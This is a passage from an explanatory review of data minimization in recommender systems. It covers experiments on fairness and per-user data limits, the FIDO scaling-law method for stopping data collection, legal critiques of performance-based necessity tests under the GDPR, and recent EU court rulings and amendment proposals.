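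The same figures do support the conjecture in another way, because women had to answer far more questions than men to get equally accurate predictions. Women's error reached 0.906 after 300 rounds, while men's reached it after roughly 185. Women probably also gave more ratings, because their profiles in this dataset are only moderately shorter. In the version that Li and colleagues used, women had 156 ratings on average and men 185. On those averages, women would have given about a third more ratings than men to reach the same error.

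In a second experiment, Sonboli and colleagues collected the same number of ratings from women as from men. After 300 rounds, the gap had reversed, with an error of 0.908 for women and 0.939 for men. Women's error was about the same as in the first experiment (0.906), but men's had risen because the system used fewer of their ratings. If the two groups' totals were equal, each man contributed on average about 40% as many ratings as each woman. Sonboli and colleagues suggest collecting more data from minorities instead, which this experiment did not test.

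Li and colleagues repeated the work with three deep-learning recommenders and also compared users over and under 45, measuring the difference between the groups' average NDCG@10. For a recommender called NeuMF with random questions, the difference between men and women grew from 0.011 at the first step to 0.031 at the fifth. Asking about popular films produced larger differences, from 0.060 to 0.081. The differences grew as the system collected more data, so stopping earlier would have kept them smaller, though recommendations would have been less accurate for everyone. Li and colleagues nevertheless take the results as evidence that minimization harms fairness.

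Bufi and colleagues found that minimization generally narrowed the gaps in quality between groups, mainly because quality fell for all of them. With seven random ratings per person, kNN's gap between men and women on MovieLens shrank by 65%, but average quality fell by 78%, so the gap grew from about 14% to 22% of average quality. With the seven most recent ratings, the gap fell to about 6% of average quality. In some cases, the absolute gap widened. On the music dataset, where they grouped users by continent, it more than doubled when kNN received each person's 15 least favorite items.

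With less data, quality often falls and the gap between groups narrows, so these studies don't support a general rule that minimization widens the gap. But reaching a fixed level of quality may take more data from the group the system serves worse, as it did for women in the 2024 study. Biega and Finck point out that Article 5 doesn't rank fairness and accuracy above or below data minimization, so a controller has to respect all three.

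### A separate limit for each user

If people need different amounts of data, a single k for everyone fits the word "necessary" poorly. Leysen and colleagues raise this objection to both the 2020 definitions and the later search method by Rendle and Zhang. They propose finding a separate answer for each user:

choose the smallest I ⊆ H such that R(I) / R(H) ≥ η

H is the user's full history, I is the part the system may use, and R is the quality of the resulting ranking. The target η is the share of full-history quality that the system must keep. With η = 0.98, each user may lose at most 2% of the ranking quality they would get with H, and the size of I can differ between users.

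Finding the smallest set exactly is impractical, because a history of 59 items has more than 500 quadrillion subsets. Leysen and colleagues therefore introduced greedy removal, which starts with the full history and tries removing each item in turn. It drops the item whose removal leaves the highest quality, then repeats this until any further removal would push quality below the target. They compared greedy removal with methods that start from nothing and add items.

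They tested two recommenders, EASE and ItemKNN, on records of the films and songs people had chosen. Both recommenders score new items by their similarity to those in the user's history. The table gives the share of the data that remained with the best search method in each case.

| Recommender | Dataset | 98% of quality | 100% of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | Netflix | 49.3% | 98.5% |
| EASE | MovieLens 25M | 60.8% | 98.7% |
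| EASE | Million Song | 67.3% | 97.8% |
| ItemKNN | Netflix | 27.0% | 92.5% |
| ItemKNN | MovieLens 25M | 15.5% | 99.9% |
| ItemKNN | Million Song | 49.1% | 88.2% |

Giving up 2% of quality made a third or more of the data unnecessary, but keeping all the quality with EASE left almost nothing to remove. The way Leysen and colleagues measured quality helps explain this. Like Rendle and Zhang, they judged each smaller history by how well it reproduced the ranking from the full one. By this measure, a smaller history can match the full one but never beat it, and reaching 100% requires practically the same order among the top items. On real held-out choices from Netflix, ItemKNN scored 1.1% higher with a reduced history of less popular items than with the full history, an improvement that their measure could not have shown.

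Averaged over many users, the results on held-out choices came close to the 98% target. After greedy removal on Netflix, EASE kept 98.2% of its NDCG but only 97.2% of its recall for the top 20 items. This confirms the target for the average user, but whether each person kept 98% is still unknown.

The amount of "necessary" data also depended on the search method. For EASE on Netflix, greedy removal kept 49.3% of the data at the 98% target, while a method that added items one by one kept 77.3%.

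The system could do without a larger share of longer histories. With EASE on Netflix and a target of 99%, greedy removal kept 78% of the items in histories with fewer than 88 items, but 46% in those with 352 to 440. That still left more than 160 items on average in the longer histories, compared with fewer than 70 in the shorter ones, so no single k would suit both groups. The search also took about 61,000 runs of the recommender per user for the longer histories, compared with 368 for the shorter ones.

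People with histories of similar length also differed widely in how much the method could remove. Leysen and colleagues suggest that some people have more varied, unusual or changeable tastes, but they did not measure this.

In the earlier example with users A, B and C, separate limits at a threshold of 0.03 would take 21 ratings in total, three each from A and B and 15 from C. A uniform k of 15 would take 45. Under a 98% target, even 15 ratings would not be enough for C, because they give a quality of 0.74, which is 97.4% of the original 0.76.

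Setting these limits is difficult in practice because, as Biega and colleagues had already pointed out, a system can't measure a person's loss without the data it is supposed to give up. With a uniform k of seven, everyone reveals the same amount and C gets worse recommendations, while separate limits give C nearly full quality but require C to reveal five times as much as A or B. If C belongs to a minority whose tastes the system has rarely seen, this is the unequal data protection that Biega and colleagues warned about.

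## From a legal principle to a technical requirement

To calculate a number from the 2020 definitions, someone must first choose a quality measure, a threshold and a recommender. In 2021, Biega and Finck examined how much freedom the law leaves companies in making such choices, and whether data minimization can work in personalized services.

### Why the principle is not obsolete

Several legal scholars and industry groups had argued that purpose limitation and data minimization no longer fit an economy built on large datasets. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova wrote that big data can reach its potential only if companies gather as much data as possible and reuse it for new purposes. Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins concluded that Europe would have to abandon purpose limitation.

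Biega and Finck reply that additional data usually brings smaller and smaller improvements. Andreas Krause and Eric Horvitz had found this in personalized web search, and other researchers found it in translation and in speech and image recognition. Some standard techniques improve a model by discarding data, such as outliers or features that don't improve its predictions. Biega and Finck also cite Google's 2020 decision to delete new users' web activity by default after 3 or 18 months. This evidence supports using less data, but it doesn't establish at what point a company should stop adding more, because more data can still bring small improvements.

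In their view, the difficulty lies less in the quantity of data than in four other obstacles:

- **Measurement.** Researchers have not settled how to measure compliance, and engineers lack concrete guidelines.
- **Conflicts between principles.** Using less data can make a service less fair. A company that doesn't record gender, for example, may be unable to check whether it serves men and women equally well.
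- **Trained models.** People can withdraw their consent at any time, but removing their data from a trained model often means retraining it from scratch, which costs money and energy.
- **Enforcement.** Regulators lack resources. Anyone can read a company's privacy policy, but it is much harder to check whether the company follows it.

### What a stated metric leaves open

A company that defines its purpose as better performance still has to decide what to measure, how to measure it and whose results to count. A search engine could interview its users or count how often they rephrase their queries, which suggests that the first results were poor. Different metrics often give conflicting results about whether a change is an improvement, and many are indirect measures, such as clicks used to measure satisfaction. The company must then decide whether data has to improve the service on average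 (global data minimization) or for the person who supplied it (per-user data minimization).

Users' purposes may differ from the company's. Some people rate films to keep a record of what they have seen, and for them every rating is necessary, however little it improves recommendations. Biega and Finck suggest that a service could store such ratings separately and not use them for personalization. However, the service would have to guess why someone rated a film, and if it guessed wrong, it could delete or keep too much.

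The legal requirement to specify a purpose may not restrict these choices much. Despite the doubts in the 2020 paper about personalization as a purpose, Biega and Finck think that a video service would very likely satisfy the requirement by promising to "provide personalized video recommendations". They call purpose specification largely an exercise in skilled legal drafting. In one of their examples, a Belgian school emailed parents without hiding their addresses from one another. The Belgian regulator decided in 2021 that this breached purpose limitation, because the school could have informed parents without sharing the addresses. Biega and Finck wonder whether the email would have been lawful if the school had also listed networking between parents as a purpose.

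Biega and Finck consider the rule against incompatible reuse a stronger constraint. A shop that collects an address for billing can't use it to recommend products by location. But metrics could loosen this rule too, because they suggest that two purposes might count as compatible if their performance metrics are positively correlated. An outdoor shop could then use ratings of hiking gear to recommend clothing. Under this reading, the data that reveals most about a person's general tastes would be the easiest to reuse.

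They also raise the possibility that training a shared model counts as statistical processing and is therefore exempt from data minimization. The principle would then apply only to predictions for individuals. This seems too generous, because Article 89 of the GDPR requires safeguards for statistical processing, including respect for data minimization. The distinction also fails for matrix factorization, where the same ratings train the model and determine the user's own recommendations.

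### Deciding when to stop collecting

To test either of the 2020 definitions, a company must already hold the data it may not need. Staab and colleagues describe the same problem in much of machine learning. Methods that select the most useful features or training examples typically start with the whole dataset, so they can limit what an attacker could later obtain but not what the company collects.

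Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, tried to make the decision during collection. Biega and Finck were among the co-authors. Their method, FIDO (Framework for Inhibiting Data Overcollection), repeats three steps:

1. Collect a batch of ratings.
2. Train the recommender on samples of increasing size from the ratings collected so far, measure the error of each version on separate validation data, and fit a curve to the results.
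3. Use the slope of the curve to estimate how much one more rating would reduce the error. If the reduction is below a threshold, stop. Otherwise, collect another batch.

The error is the mean squared error, which is RMSE before taking the square root. FIDO's curve has three pieces, each with its own values of a and b:

error = a · x^(−b), where x is the number of ratings

The three pieces follow a pattern that Joel Hestness and colleagues found in other areas of machine learning. The error is high with very little data, falls steadily as data accumulates, and then levels off. FIDO places the boundaries between the pieces where the values of b on either side differ most.

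On each piece, one more rating reduces the error by about a · b · x^(−b−1). If a is 2 and b is 0.1, the expected reduction is 0.2 · x^(−1.1). With a threshold of 0.0000002, or 0.02 per 100,000 ratings, FIDO would stop at about 285,000 ratings, when the expected reduction falls to the threshold.

Shanmugam and colleagues tested the method by revealing existing ratings in batches. The table shows how much data each method collected at this threshold from 1,500 people's ratings of businesses in the GoogleLocal dataset. The ideal rule uses the measured error at every dataset size, including sizes a company would not yet have reached.

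| Method | Share of data collected |
|---|---|
| Ideal rule | 42% |
| FIDO | 41% |
| Slope between the last two measurements | 39% |
| Simple power law (one piece) | 62% |
| Power law with an exponential cutoff | 25% |

Fitting a simple power law leads to collecting too much data because it extends the steady improvement of the middle phase into the phase where the error levels off. Comparing only the last two measurements did almost as well as FIDO here, but it was less reliable in other tests. In one of these, the ideal rule collected 96% of the data, FIDO 88% and the two-measurement method 23%.

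FIDO reduces the need to hold data in advance but does not remove it. In the experiments, the starting data and the validation data each made up 10% of all ratings. The validation data also has to represent the users, so a company may need to update it as tastes change. A flat curve shows only that more data would barely improve the recommendations, which could still be poor.

FIDO worked less well for individuals. When Shanmugam and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each user, the results varied widely, partly because each person had few validation ratings. For about 20% of users, more data made the predictions worse, whereas FIDO's curve assumes that more data improves them. Shanmugam and colleagues concluded that the return on additional data may be the wrong measure for individual users.

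Shanmugam and colleagues also tried active feature acquisition, in which the system requests the ratings it is least certain about. This method needed less data to reach the same threshold, but a small group of users supplied most of it. People who gave more data tended to get better recommendations, and some might accept that exchange. But the method worked less well when the starting data covered only some of the users, as it would when new people join. They therefore recommend collecting ratings at random.

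### Who decides what is necessary?

The main objection to performance-based data minimization is that it lets companies set their own limits:

1. Data is necessary only to the extent that a stated measure of quality depends on it.
2. The amount of necessary data therefore depends on the metric, the threshold and the model.
3. The company chooses all three.
4. So the company decides how much data is necessary.

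The experiments support the second premise. In the 2020 experiment, the number of ratings needed depended on the model and the metric. With a threshold of 0.03, SVD needs one random rating per user for NDCG@10 but seven for RMSE. In one of the tests with active feature acquisition, halving the threshold raised the ideal rule's share from 42% to 75%. Technical details such as batch size also matter. With random collection on GoogleLocal, increasing the batch size from 0.5% to 7% of the available ratings raised the ideal rule's share from 35% to 47%. Leysen and colleagues found a similar dependence on the search method.

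Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge that a company acting in bad faith could choose a type of model that needs a lot of personal data. Biega and Finck warn that the rule could encourage this, because a company that wants more data benefits from an algorithm that performs badly with less. If that algorithm is also less accurate, users give up more data for a worse service. A company acting in good faith could also get more data this way, since advanced models often need more and richer companies can afford to run them.

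Regulators would also struggle to detect manipulation. A company could request 20 ratings that all seem necessary because removing any one of them lowers quality, even though a different set of five would have worked about as well.

*Reconciling AI with the Data Minimization Principle*, by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL, 2025), offers a partial reply about the choice of model. It reports that when several methods can achieve the same outcome, CNIL, the French data protection regulator, prefers the one that needs the least personal data and poses the lowest privacy risk. This would support the objection under Recital 39 to using kNN when SVD does better with less data. CNIL's position helps less when the model that needs more data is slightly better, because somebody still has to decide whether the improvement justifies the extra data.

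The law also limits the choice of metric, because a company has to judge necessity against the purpose it actually pursues. The objection is most convincing for the threshold, because the law provides no comparable standard for it. Biega and Finck want the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, to issue concrete guidance. If the Board set thresholds, the third premise would no longer hold. Even without official thresholds, regulators can challenge specific choices if a company must disclose its metric, threshold and model. Biega and Finck still doubt that such tests can fully automate compliance, because legal principles depend on context and measuring compliance may often cost too much.

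### What users consider necessary

Users could also have a say in what is necessary. For *I’m not convinced that they don’t collect more than is necessary* (2024), Sharma, Kyi and colleagues, including Biega, interviewed 25 search engine users and 10 experts in the EU and the UK. Most users could say little about data minimization at first, so the researchers showed them a short video about it.

The participants then rated how long a search engine needs to store different types of data to give good results. The scale ran from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("indefinitely"), with 2 meaning a few days. Financial searches averaged 1.77, and political and medical searches 2.16 each. Some participants thought location, behavior and entertainment data were more useful. One understood why past locations would help find restaurants, but saw no need to store searches about politics, because their political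 preferences never changed.

Participants cared about how sensitive their data was as well as how useful it was. Most wanted search engines to collect as little as possible about topics such as health, politics and money. But they were more willing to let a search engine keep medical searches to improve results for others, such as people with rare symptoms, than for themselves. A metric based only on search quality cannot capture these preferences, because it gives a medical search and a film search the same value if they improve results equally.

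These ratings don't show how much data a search engine needs, since the participants could only guess. Their answers may also reflect what they were comfortable sharing. The study is more useful as evidence of which tradeoffs people want to control.

Many participants wanted settings to control what type of data a search engine keeps and for how long, and most of the experts considered this practical. Some participants also suggested alerts when a search engine collects more than it needs. One expert liked the idea but knew of no benchmark for comparing a company's practices with the data minimization principle. The experts were more worried about a proposal to separate searches for oneself from searches for others. User controls like this can create additional personal data. If parents labeled searches about their children, for example, the search engine could use the labels to build profiles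 of the children.

### Courts, regulators and proposed amendments

The Court of Justice of the European Union has judged necessity without measuring performance. In *Schrems v Meta* (C-446/21, October 2024), it ruled that data minimization prevents a social network from using all the personal data it obtains, on and off its platform, for targeted advertising without a time limit or any distinction between types of data. The court did not specify how much data would be acceptable.

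*Mousse* (C-394/23, January 2025) concerned the French rail company SNCF Connect, which required online customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The Court held that personalizing commercial messages with these titles did not appear indispensable to the transport contract, because the company could use generic, inclusive greetings. This is a problem for a purely performance-based test, because the Court did not treat a more personal greeting as enough to make the data necessary. The reasoning may apply less directly to services whose customers sign up specifically for personal recommendations.

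No regulator appears to have adopted a performance test either. British and Norwegian guidance comes closest. According to Biega and Finck, it suggests examining learning curves, which show how performance changes with more data, but gives no detailed instructions. Some cases can be decided without a learning curve. CIPL describes one in which CNIL refused a drug company access to the records of all active patients at the medical centers taking part in a study. Most of these patients did not have prostate cancer, and CNIL considered the scale disproportionate.

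CIPL is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, funded by the firm, more than 85 member companies and others. It argues that data minimization should be flexible and should not prevent the use of large datasets when a legitimate purpose requires them. Its proposed necessity test resembles performance-based data minimization. Organizations would define success with metrics, try smaller datasets and check whether results level off as they add data.

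But CIPL is inconsistent about how strict the test should be. It says data must be essential and "not merely useful", yet it would allow extra data when the benefits outweigh the risks to the people concerned. It also wants flexibility to keep data whose value may emerge only later, which would make it harder to show that any data is unnecessary. The same necessity test applies to prompts for language models, where Staab and colleagues consider it an open problem to select the least personal context sufficient for a task.

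The proposed GDPR amendments are still under negotiation. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, dates the European Commission's proposal to November 2025. The proposal left the wording of the data minimization principle unchanged. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on October 21, 2026. White reported that the Council wants to streamline AI training in its negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI*, criticized the Council's text for creating "massive loopholes for AI". Looser rules on AI training could let companies claim that data is necessary for more purposes, even if the necessity test stays the same.
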